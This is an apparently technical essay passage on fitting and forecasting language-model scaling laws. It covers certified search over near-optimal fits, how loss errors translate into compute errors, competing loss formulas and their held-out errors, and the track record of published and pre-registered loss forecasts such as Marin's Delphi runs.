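We can't tell from an ordinary search how far it stopped from the minimum, because it evaluates only individual sets of constants. Branch and bound calculates a limit on how good any fit in a whole region could be, and discards the region if that limit is worse than a fit already found.

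To get such limits cheaply, Mlodozeniec and Frei change the variables. Let s be the logarithm of a model's size divided by the size of the smallest model in the data, and t the same for tokens. The law becomes

L = E + P·p^s + Q·q^t

Here P and Q are the parameter term and the data term at the smallest N and D, and p = exp(−α) and q = exp(−β). Since s and t are never negative for the training runs, raising any of the five new constants never lowers the loss predicted for those runs. The new constants also have convenient sizes. In the Besiroglu refit, A is 482, but P for the smallest Chinchilla model is about 1.08 nats.

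A box is a set of ranges, one for each constant. For a given run, the lowest loss predicted by any law in the box comes from setting E, A and B to the bottom of their ranges and α and β to the top. The highest comes from setting each constant to the opposite end. Two calculations per run therefore bound the predictions of all the infinitely many laws in the box.

For simplicity, this example leaves out the data term and uses a box with E between 1.7 and 1.8, P between 1.0 and 1.2, and p between 0.70 and 0.75. For a model ten times the size of the smallest, s is 2.30, so the predictions range from 1.7 + 1.0 × 0.70^2.30 = 2.14 to 1.8 + 1.2 × 0.75^2.30 = 2.42. If the observed loss is 2.50, every law in the box predicts a loss at least 3.3 percent too low. If the observed loss is 2.30, some law in the box might match it exactly, so the unavoidable error is zero. Applying the Huber function to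 these unavoidable errors and averaging over all runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box.

The bound can be lower than the error of any law in the box, because the law that comes closest to one run may be far from another, but it tightens as the boxes shrink. The algorithm starts with one large box and repeatedly splits the most promising box in half along its widest side. At each split it tests the laws at the corners and discards any box whose lower bound is above the best error found so far. The search stops when the best error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound, so the error of the best fit is certainly within that tolerance of the true minimum.

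A variant of this search produces prediction bands. It starts with the box that allows the highest loss at the target scale and discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. It stops when every law in the next box fits well enough, or nearly so. The loss at that box's top corner is the upper edge of the band, and searching for the lowest loss in the same way gives the lower edge. For the three-constant law, each edge took less than a minute to compute.

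The computation required grows quickly with the number of constants. With five, Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the minimum fitting error, so the figures of 2 to 180 percent are backed by a proof. Certifying bands at the tiny tolerances that the real data require would have taken too much computation, so the 14-fold to 146-fold spreads come from a local search with 20 starting points. This search can miss extreme laws, but every law it finds does fit that well, so the true spreads among fits that good are at least as wide. The guarantees apply only within the starting box, which they made larger than the usual search range.

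A certified range can also miss the true loss if the formula is wrong. In the artificial example, every law within 1 percent of the best fit predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The curve that generated the data gives about 0.045 there, so the whole certified range is too high by a factor of at least 2.6. The data flatten because the exponent changes, but the three-constant law can only represent this as an approach to a floor.

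### From an error in loss to an error in compute

The differences between forecasts look much larger in compute than in loss. To see why, solve the frontier law L = E + K·C^(−γ) for C, as Zhao and Ren do for a general power law:

C = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ)

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives dC/C = −dL / (γ(L − E)). For a small error ΔL in the predicted loss, the relative error in compute is therefore

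ΔC/C ≈ ΔL / (γ(L − E))

With the refit's γ of 0.178, any percentage error in the reducible loss, L − E, becomes a percentage error about 5.6 times as large in compute. The reducible loss shrinks as models grow, so the same error in nats is a larger percentage of it at larger scales.

At 10^21 FLOP, the refit has a reducible loss of 0.488 nats, so γ(L − E) is 0.087. If the true loss is 0.01 nats above the forecast, reaching the forecast loss takes about 12 percent more compute. At 10^28 FLOP, the reducible loss is 0.028 nats and γ(L − E) is 0.0049, so the same 0.01-nat error means reaching the forecast loss takes 5.7 times the compute. This figure comes from the exact expression, (1 + ΔL/(L − E))^(1/γ), because the small-change approximation, which gives about 200 percent more compute, is inaccurate for a change this large.

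These figures assume that E is right and the error is in K. An error in E can be worse. If the true E is one standard error (0.03 nats) above the refit's estimate, no amount of compute will lower the loss to the 1.845 nats that the refit predicts at 10^28 FLOP.

The 14-fold and 146-fold spreads in compute are also less startling when converted to loss. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.07 nats, or roughly 4 percent of the loss, and a 146-fold difference to about 0.13 nats, or roughly 7 percent. Czech and colleagues point out that at very large budgets the law puts the loss close to E for every reasonable split between model size and data, so the choice of split hardly affects it. An error of a few hundredths of a nat may be tolerable to a forecaster who wants to know the loss at a fixed budget, but one who wants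 to know when a developer could afford to reach a target loss faces the full error in compute.

### Seed noise and bootstrap intervals

A band of near-optimal fits comes from varying the constants while holding the observed losses fixed. But training the same models again with another random initialisation or data order would have given slightly different losses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation for a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Over five runs, changing both the initialisation and the data order gave a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats. Changing only the initialisation gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. This variation is about three times what Hoffmann and colleagues found in their 1.1-billion-parameter models.

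This noise affects a forecast less when the runs are more widely spaced. With one run at each of five evenly spaced budgets on the refit's frontier, we can estimate E, K and γ and forecast the loss at 300 times the largest budget. The standard deviation of that forecast is about 5.5 times that of a single run if the budgets span a factor of 100, and about twice if they span a factor of 10,000. With the noise that Hoffmann and colleagues measured and a largest run of 10^21 FLOP, the forecast errors are 0.014 and 0.005 nats, equivalent to factors of about 1.6 and 1.2 in compute. Lourie and colleagues add that an error near the middle of the fitted range affects the forecast less than one near the ends, so the runs at the ends are the most important to repeat or tune carefully.

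Seed noise and near-optimal fits are closely related. When very different parameter values fit almost equally well, a small change in the losses can move the best fit a long way. Adding the two uncertainties would therefore count some of the uncertainty twice. The remedies differ, though, because averaging repeated runs reduces seed noise but does little about the collinearity that Kricheli and colleagues found in runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio.

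A flat valley produces a wide bootstrap interval, like the standard error of 1,300 on B in the OpenEuroLLM fit, unless the refits stop early, as they did in the original Chinchilla paper. Computing the near-optimal band helps detect early stopping. If the band is much wider than the bootstrap interval at a tolerance that noise alone could explain, the refits probably did not cover the valley. The band does not assign probabilities, though, so a law at its edge may be much less likely than one in the middle.

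### What a forecast should report

A forecast from this law should be a range. One simple way to calculate it is to add the two variances that Li and colleagues use in *Spend Less, Fit Better* to choose training runs, the variance within each plausible fit and the variance between fits. Take the first and last laws in the table at the start of this section, which predict 1.969 and 2.020 nats at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and suppose that each has a standard error of 0.01 nats and equal weight. A forecaster who kept only one law would report an uncertainty of 0.01 nats. The two predictions have a standard deviation of 0.0255 nats, so keeping both laws gives a total uncertainty of √(0.010² + 0.0255²), or 0.027 nats, which comes mostly from not knowing which law is right.

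*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) produces a full probability distribution for the rest of the curve. It argues that a point estimate is too risky a basis for deciding whether to use more compute. The distribution depends on the prior, which is the set of assumptions about which curves are plausible before seeing any data. The prior has more influence far from the runs. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010) recommends the simpler approach of predicting from a collection of reasonable fits, because the constants of any single fit are unreliable.

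A scaling-law forecast should include the highest and lowest loss that the near-optimal fits predict at the target N and D, along with the tolerance that defines "near-optimal". The tolerance should depend on the number of runs and their measured noise, because 1 percent is very strict for ten runs but only moderately strict for a hundred. The forecast should also include how far it extrapolates and some evidence that the search came close to the minimum fitting error, ideally a lower bound on that error.

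A forecast of compute or a date needs its own range in those units, found by solving each near-optimal law for the compute that reaches the target loss. Converting the middle of the loss range and adding a symmetrical error bar would hide the long tail on the high-compute side. Some of the laws may have an E above the target, in which case the range has no upper limit because no amount of compute would be enough under those laws.

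## Whether the additive formula is the right one

A range of near-optimal fits includes only laws of the form E + A/N^α + B/D^β, but the true loss may follow another formula. Because this formula adds the data term to the parameter term, it implies that doubling a given amount of training text lowers the loss by the same number of nats for a small model as for a large one. It also implies that α and β are the same at every scale.

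Hoffmann and colleagues motivated this form with an identity. If L_N is the loss of the best possible network with N parameters, then

L(N,D) = E + (L_N − E) + (L(N,D) − L_N)

The first bracket depends only on N. The second is the extra loss from training in one pass over a finite sample, and the identity allows it to depend on N too. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that it doesn't, citing theory in which stochastic optimisation converges at a rate independent of the number of parameters. But that theory mostly covers convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Even for convex problems, the constant multiplying the rate can vary with the network. The theory also suggests exponents of about one half, well above the 0.34 and 0.28 that they fitted.

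The additive assumption is easy to test with enough runs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models and measured how much the loss fell each time D grew by a factor of √2 at a fixed N. Under the additive law, this drop should be the same for every model size, because E and the parameter term cancel, but they found that it varied with size. In Farseer, the more flexible formula they fitted instead, going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.015 bits per character for a 200-million-parameter model and by about 0.021 for a 6.4-billion-parameter model. The data exponent falls from 0.42 to 0.21 between those two sizes.

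Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, reached a similar conclusion from the same runs without choosing a formula first. They fitted small polynomial surfaces to neighbouring runs and used them to estimate the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which is zero for any additive law. It was nonzero across the grid and mostly negative, so extra data usually reduced the loss more for larger models.

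### The main rivals

Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula already had an interaction of this kind. It raises the sum of the two terms to a power. With its fitted exponents, the balance between the terms depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times larger needs about 4.7 times as much data to keep the same balance. But the exponent on the sum also sets how fast the data term falls, and the formula has no E.

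Skaling, the formula of Videau and colleagues, keeps Chinchilla's constants and adds a free outer exponent, k. At k = 1 it is the additive law. When k is between 0 and 1, reducing the data term lowers the loss more if the parameter term is already smaller. For example, if k = 0.4 and both terms equal 1, halving the data term lowers the reducible loss from 2^0.4 to 1.5^0.4, a drop of 0.143. If a larger model has already halved the parameter term, the same cut in the data term lowers the loss by 0.176.

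Farseer goes further and makes both the size of the data term and its exponent depend on N. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fixes a different defect, which is that the additive formula can predict a loss far above that of uniform guessing. Under the original Chinchilla constants, a model trained on one token has a data term of 410.7 nats, about 40 times the loss from guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens. Bryant and Liu's formula levels off at the loss of uniform guessing, L₀, and includes a penalty for overfitting.

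A broken power law lets the exponent change with scale. With one break, the loss above its floor is

b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^c₁/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

This falls with exponent c₀ for small x and c₀ + c₁ for large x. The constant d sets where the exponent changes, and f sets how gradually it changes. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several variables at once, including N, D and the learning rate.

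| Formula | Predicted loss | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D) | 4 |
| Additive (Chinchilla) | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 |
| Skaling | E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | 6 |
| Bryant and Liu | E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ and T the tokens seen, counting repeats | 8 |
| Farseer | exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂)·D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁)) | 9 |
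| Broken power law in one variable | a floor plus a power law with n breaks | 3 + 3n |
| Unified neural scaling law | a floor plus combinations of multivariate broken power laws | depends on the breaks chosen |

### Errors on held-out runs

Videau and colleagues fitted three of these formulas with the same optimiser and used them to predict held-out runs. They used the Farseer runs, their own SK-Grid, and the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the loss.

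| Runs | Formula | Larger N | Larger D | Both larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Additive | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Farseer | Farseer | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| SK-Grid | Additive | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| SK-Grid | Farseer | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Chinchilla | Additive | 1.16 | 0.63 | – |
| Chinchilla | Skaling | 1.28 | 0.51 | – |
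| Chinchilla | Farseer | 1.23 | 1.12 | – |

On the two newer grids, adding the coupling exponent k at least halves the error when only one of N and D is larger. There is less evidence for runs that are larger in both. Skaling barely helps on the seven Farseer runs of this kind, but it helps a lot on the three SK-Grid runs. On the Chinchilla runs, the fitted k is 0.77, which is closer to 1, and the two formulas do about equally well.

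Farseer's poor results here conflict with those of its developers. On six held-out targets, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Li and colleagues report an average error of 0.50 percent for Farseer and 2.68 percent for the additive law. The way the formula was fitted probably explains much of the conflict. Li and colleagues estimated its nine constants in stages, starting with the differences between neighbouring runs. When they fitted all nine at once, from over 30,000 starting points, the errors were about ten times larger. Videau and colleagues also tried the staged method, but it did not help significantly. Bryant and Liu fitted all nine constants directly and got an error of about 0.7 percent on the tenth of the Farseer runs that used the most compute, compared with 2.2 percent for the additive law and 0.5 percent for their own formula.

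The additive law's errors also depend on how it is fitted. Videau and colleagues removed E by subtracting the losses of pairs of runs, fitted the other constants to these differences, and then estimated E. They used every pair in which one run had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss. This reduced the additive law's error on the seven large Farseer runs from 2.46 to 0.79 percent, lower than Skaling's error with either fitting method. On SK-Grid the error fell only from 5.17 to 3.67 percent. A badly estimated E therefore seems to cause most of the additive law's error on the large Farseer runs, while on SK-Grid the formula itself is the more likely cause.

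In its developers' tests, the unified law had the lowest error on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image-classification tasks, and simplified versions of it did best on the rest. Caballero and colleagues report that its error was 0.4 percent on Chinchilla runs obtained from Hoffmann and colleagues, compared with 1.7 percent for the additive law. They choose the number of breaks by holding back some of the data and checking which version predicts it best, which at least partly limits the law's flexibility. Nobody else in this literature has yet repeated the comparison on the Farseer runs or SK-Grid.

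### The price of extra constants

An extra constant can remove a systematic error, but having to estimate it from the data can increase the random error. Suppose the additive law's forecast has a systematic error of 2 percent and a random error of 0.5 percent. Its typical error is √(2² + 0.5²), or 2.06 percent. A constant that removes the systematic error but doubles the random error reduces this to 1 percent. If the systematic error were only 0.5 percent, the additive law's typical error would be 0.71 percent, and adding the constant would raise it to 1 percent.

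A richer formula is therefore most useful when there are many well-tuned runs across a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. With runs at a single ratio r, it has no advantage over the additive law. If α = β and D = rN, Skaling reduces to E + ψ/N^(αk), a constant plus one power law, which the additive law can match exactly. Videau and colleagues fitted a separate curve of this form at each of 14 ratios and predicted the Farseer runs that used the most compute with an average error of 0.99 percent. The additive law, fitted to all ratios together, had an error of 2.34 percent, and Skaling had an error of 0.60 percent.

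The main drawback of the extra constants is that they make E less certain. A smaller k makes the reducible loss fall more slowly, which produces much the same curve as a higher floor. When Videau and colleagues freed k, the estimate of E fell from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid. They do not conclude from the Farseer result that the loss has no floor, because none of the runs gets close enough to one. On the tenth of the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, Bryant and Liu's formula has about a third of the additive law's error, but its 95 percent interval for E runs from 0.42 to 1.88 nats. The additive refit gives E a standard error of only 0.03, partly because the additive formula excludes the alternatives.

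Flexible formulas can also make implausible predictions at extreme model sizes. With its published constants, Farseer's formula predicts that an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 0.002 bits per character, no matter how little text it was trained on. This isn't a problem at 25 billion parameters, but it is a good reason not to use the formula for models thousands of times larger.

On the Farseer runs, the three surfaces imply different ways to spend compute. According to Li and colleagues, the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. In the fits by Videau and colleagues, it is nearly flat under the additive law and falls under Skaling. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the additive law gives about 380 tokens per parameter and Skaling gives between 20 and 40. Videau and colleagues' formula-free estimates also show the ratio falling within the range of the data. On SK-Grid,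 however, Skaling gives a rising ratio. Li and colleagues point out that a rising ratio matches what recent developers do, but this is weak support, because developers also train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

### Training choices that change the curve

Sometimes two laws disagree because the researchers trained or counted differently. In the best-known case, Kaplan and Hoffmann disagree over how fast the best model size grows with compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs. The table shows the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

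| Setup | Growth exponent of the best model size | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the last layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities, when they counted compute. In the smallest models this layer accounts for most of the compute. They also used the same warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, for every model. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the best training length for many small models, so these models needed extra data to get past it. Their batches also held about half a million tokens each, so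 small models received only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning-rate schedule explained why their scaling exponent differed from Kaplan and colleagues', but when Porian and colleagues matched the schedule's decay to each run, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. Decay still matters for forecasting, because it lowered the loss substantially at every scale they tested. Better warm-up and tuning lowered the loss a lot for small models and only slightly for large ones. Poorly tuned small models therefore make the curve look too steep, and a forecast based on them will be too optimistic.

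The learning-rate schedule may also affect which formula fits. When Caballero and colleagues tested the formulas on transformers trained at a constant learning rate, the additive law's error was 7.2 percent and the unified law's was 0.8 percent. Videau and colleagues suspect that tuning affects how strongly N and D appear to interact, and that this partly explains why k is 0.31 on the carefully tuned SK-Grid and 0.77 on the Chinchilla runs. The type of text probably matters too, since k was between 0.77 and 0.90 for the Farseer team's models trained on code.

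Parameter counting offers another explanation for the Kaplan result. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, approximate the total number of parameters in a Chinchilla-style model as

N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings, so the two counts differ mainly for small models. Simulating Kaplan's small models from the Chinchilla law and leaving out the embeddings gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the law's own exponent is 0.46 to 0.51. This overlaps with Porian's first correction, because the last layer is about as large as the embedding table.

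Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, but Li and colleagues found that counting the embeddings made the error more than four times larger when they extrapolated to 25.1 billion parameters. Pearce and Song were studying how to divide compute among small models, while Li and colleagues were predicting the loss of a large one. Porian and colleagues leave out the embedding table, which needs almost no arithmetic, but count the last layer. Whichever method is used, a forecaster has to count the future model's parameters in the same way as those in the fit.

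Repeated data changes the meaning of D. The additive law can't distinguish a trillion different tokens from 100 billion tokens seen ten times. One remedy, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = D·[1 + R·(1 − exp(−(T/D − 1)/R))]

Here D is the number of unique tokens, T is the total number of tokens seen, including repeats, and R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R is 15, four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes is worth more than one pass over 16 times as much.

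In this formula, a larger model never does worse. In Bryant and Liu's formula it can, because the overfitting term c·N^γ/D^δ grows with N, so a fixed amount of text has a best model size even with unlimited compute. Some of Muennighoff's runs repeat their text thousands of times. For the runs in that set with the most unique data, Bryant and Liu's formula had a prediction error of about 5 percent, compared with 7 percent for the effective-data formula and 11 percent for the additive law. These errors are much larger than those for fresh text, so forecasts for developers who run short of text should have wider ranges.

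### Uncertainty about the formula

More runs and better fitting reduce the uncertainty about a formula's constants, but they do not correct a wrong formula. The two SK-Grid fits show how large the error from a wrong formula can be. The table gives each fit's predictions at 20 tokens per parameter, calculated from the average constants that Videau and colleagues report.

| Parameters | Tokens | Additive | Skaling |
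|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 9 billion | 180 billion | 2.19 | 2.10 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.85 | 1.51 |

The two formulas agree in the middle of the data, but their predictions for the largest model differ by 0.34 nats. Skaling's prediction there is far below the additive law's E of 1.75, which had a standard deviation of only 0.02 across refits on different subsets of the runs. An interval built from the uncertainty in the additive law's constants would therefore exclude Skaling's prediction, even though Skaling did better on the held-out runs.

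Bootstrap intervals leave out the error from using a wrong formula, because every refit uses the same one. Bryant and Liu recommend conformal prediction, which builds the interval from actual forecasting errors. To forecast at higher compute, they sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the 40 percent that used the least, and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this with the cut raised in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 85 percent. The range containing the middle 90 percent of the errors becomes the interval for a new prediction. This interval includes the error from a wrong formula if that error is similar in the real forecast and the test forecasts. The error will probably be larger in the real forecast if the tests extrapolate tenfold and the real forecast a thousandfold. Fitting several formulas and reporting all their predictions gives some idea of how much larger.

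Both methods would fail if the curve had a break beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues simulated a task with a sudden improvement, using noiseless data generated from their own formula. Even then, they could extrapolate past the break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it.

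## How well fitted laws have predicted the loss of larger models

Most of the held-out errors so far come from runs that already existed when researchers chose their formulas. Forecasting a run's loss before training it is a harder test. Most published forecasts of this kind have come within about 1 percent of the actual loss, usually for runs that used a few hundred times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

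### The record so far

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast, for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI needed training methods that behave predictably across scales because extensive tuning isn't feasible for a model that large. Its researchers fitted a power law in compute with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models trained in the same way, and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The smaller models had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, so the extrapolation was much longer than in the later tests. OpenAI described the forecast's accuracy as "high" but gave no percentage. It also published the forecast only along with the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it had made other forecasts that failed.

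By 2025, researchers had tested 300-fold extrapolation on a set of 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used small runs to predict the validation loss of two much larger runs. One was compute-optimal, with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter. The second run provides one of the few long-range tests far from the compute-optimal frontier.

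In 2026, Will Held and the Marin community, an open project that publishes its code, data and training logs, pre-registered a forecast for their Delphi models, recording it with a date before anyone knew the result. They fitted a law to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and forecast the final loss of a run of 10^23 FLOP, 333 times the largest budget in the fit. Marin's *About Delphi* lists that run at 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter. Its final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

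Marin then forecast the loss of a different kind of network, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast as 2.252 nats for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. The actual loss was lower. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts it within 1 percent of the forecast, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.252 nats. A lower loss benefits the developer, but it is still a forecasting error. On the refitted Chinchilla frontier, if the loss at 10^23 FLOP was 1 percent below the forecast, the run could have reached the forecast loss with about 40 percent less compute.

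The next Marin model had 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its planned compute as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Marin first trained four smaller models, which together used about 1 percent of that, so the extrapolation distance was more than 100. Hall wrote early in the run that it was "lining up with our predictions". Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, compared the run's losses with Marin's law, L = E + A·C^(−α), which Marin fitted separately at each stage of training with E fixed at 1.5. Over 14 checkpoints in the first 14.6 percent of the run, the law's average error was 0.058 nats, or about 2.5 percent. Losses early in a run are harder to compare with a forecast than final losses, and the error at the end could be larger or smaller.

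The additive law has also worked well on a problem unrelated to text. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fitted all five constants to 136 runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
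|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10^19 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10^19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10^20 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10^20 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26 percent, even though the runs barely determined some of the constants. Any E between 0 and about 0.2 fitted almost equally well, and a change in α could offset a change in A.

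The test was easier than the 113-fold distance suggests, though. All five models trained on the same amount of data, about 2.8 passes over a billion jets, so only N varied. The data term makes up about 97 percent of the largest model's predicted loss, and the measured losses differ by less than 4 percent. Guessing the average of the five losses for every model would have given an error of only about 1 percent. The law predicted that the loss would fall by 0.0240 from the smallest of these models to the largest. It fell by 0.0276, so the predicted improvement was 13 percent too small.

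The table compares these forecasts.

| Run | Formula | Extrapolation distance | Public before the result | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | aC^b + c | 1,000 to 10,000 | no | no percentage given |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | law for compute-optimal runs | 333 | pre-registered | within 0.2% |
| Marin, 129 billion parameters | – | – | yes | up to 1% below forecast |
| Marin, 535 billion parameters, first 14.6% of training | 1.5 + A·C^(−α) | over 100 | yes | about 2.5% |
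| Particle-physics models | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 to 113 | no | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |

### Forecasts that missed

The Delphi runs also provide one of the clearest failures. Li and Liu fitted the five-constant law to the 81 small runs and predicted the loss of the seven larger ones: three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The average error was 0.149 nats, about eight times the 0.018 nats of the Delphi team's own forecasts. The small runs evidently contained enough information for a good forecast, but this fit did not produce one.

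Li and Liu predicted the losses much more accurately by correcting the law's errors with TabPFN, a general-purpose model for finding patterns in tables of numbers. They gave TabPFN the five-constant law's errors on the small runs and used it to predict the law's errors on the large ones. This reduced the average error to 0.009 nats, although the error at 10^23 FLOP was still 0.032. The law's errors therefore followed a pattern that was already visible in the small runs. Either a wrong formula or a fitting search that stopped at a poor set of constants could cause this. Li and Liu made these predictions after the results were public, so they are weaker evidence than Marin's forecast.

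*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, on the same models, a power law predicting loss in bits per byte from compute also became inaccurate when the researchers held out enough of the larger models. Marin used this relationship as the first step of its benchmark forecasts. A law that is accurate over one extrapolation may therefore be inaccurate over a longer one, even within a single model family.

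The additive law can also predict poorly near the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, where developers most need it to be accurate. Videau and colleagues split the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute into three groups by tokens per parameter. In the group nearest the optimal ratio, the additive law's error was 3.47 percent, compared with its overall average of 2.34 percent. Skaling's error stayed below 0.9 percent in all three groups.

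Researchers comparing methods on public data reported most of these failures. Developers have less reason to publish a forecast that missed, and a laboratory that abandons a disappointing run may never report its forecast. The published record therefore probably makes scaling laws look more reliable than they are.

### Accurate forecasts and the wide spread of fits

Marin forecast the loss to within 0.2 percent from the Delphi data. Yet on Delphi, as on three other datasets, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that laws fitting no worse than the standard one gave compute estimates that differed at least 14-fold.

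Part of the explanation is that Mlodozeniec and Frei compared the two extremes of the range, while a forecaster's single law may be near the middle. But the five-constant fit failed on Delphi, which shows that the range is still a real danger. On the refitted Chinchilla frontier, an error of 0.149 nats at 10^23 FLOP would correspond to at least a 19-fold error in compute.

Marin also controlled almost everything that could have changed the shape of the loss curve. According to Marin, every Delphi model has the same architecture, tokeniser, mixture of training text and optimiser. A fixed rule sets the learning rate as the number of training tokens grows.

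The recipe also fixes the model size and number of tokens for each compute budget. Marin therefore only had to predict loss along the compute-optimal frontier, where it didn't need to separate A from B. This made the task easier but can't explain the whole difference, because Mlodozeniec and Frei also compared their laws along a single line, at 20 tokens per parameter.

The remaining explanation is that a small percentage error in loss can correspond to a large error in compute. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla frontier to convert a 0.2 percent error in loss into an error in compute. It assumes that the true loss is higher than the forecast and that E is correct.

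| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss (nats) | 2.032 | 1.845 |
| Share of the loss that is E | 89% | 98% |
| 0.2% of the loss (nats) | 0.0041 | 0.0037 |
| The same error as a share of the reducible loss | 1.9% | 13% |
| Extra compute needed to reach the forecast loss | 11% | about 100% |

An 11 percent error in compute is still excellent for a 333-fold extrapolation. At 10^28 FLOP, the same percentage error in loss would mean a developer needed twice the forecast compute. Delphi has its own text, tokeniser and constants, so these figures are only a guide to its error in compute.

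A forecast's percentage error in total loss should also be compared with the error from assuming no improvement. On the same Chinchilla frontier, the loss falls by 0.39 nats between 3 × 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP. Assuming no improvement would give an error of 19 percent, so an error of 0.2 percent shows skill. Between 3 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, the loss falls by only 0.05 nats, and the same assumption would give an error of less than 3 percent. An error of 0.2 percent would be about 1 percent of the improvement in the first range and 7 percent in the second.

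The accuracy of Marin's forecast for the largest run may also be partly luck. If the method's errors were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percent, about one forecast in six would still land within 0.2 percent of the result. The average error over the seven Delphi runs is 0.018 nats, or about 0.7 percent if their losses are around 2.5 nats. If the 0.2 and 0.7 percent figures refer to the same measure of loss, the forecast for the largest run was more accurate than the method usually is, and 0.7 percent is a better guide to the error of the next forecast.

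### What pre-registration adds

A researcher who already knows the result can try several formulas, leave out a few runs that don't fit, and report the combination that predicts best. Because many laws fit the small runs about equally well, one of them will often pass close to the large run by chance. Pre-registering the forecast rules out this kind of selection, and publishing it before the run ends also makes a failure harder to hide. I would therefore give the Delphi forecast more weight than a retrospective fit with the same error.

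A forecaster has to settle in advance which loss counts, at which checkpoint, and how to score the forecast. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast for the model's final result on Paloma, a collection of texts for measuring how well language models predict. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that Marin changed the data mixture during the run and extended the context from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Both can change the loss for reasons unrelated to the scaling law, so a forecast should specify which such changes it takes into account.

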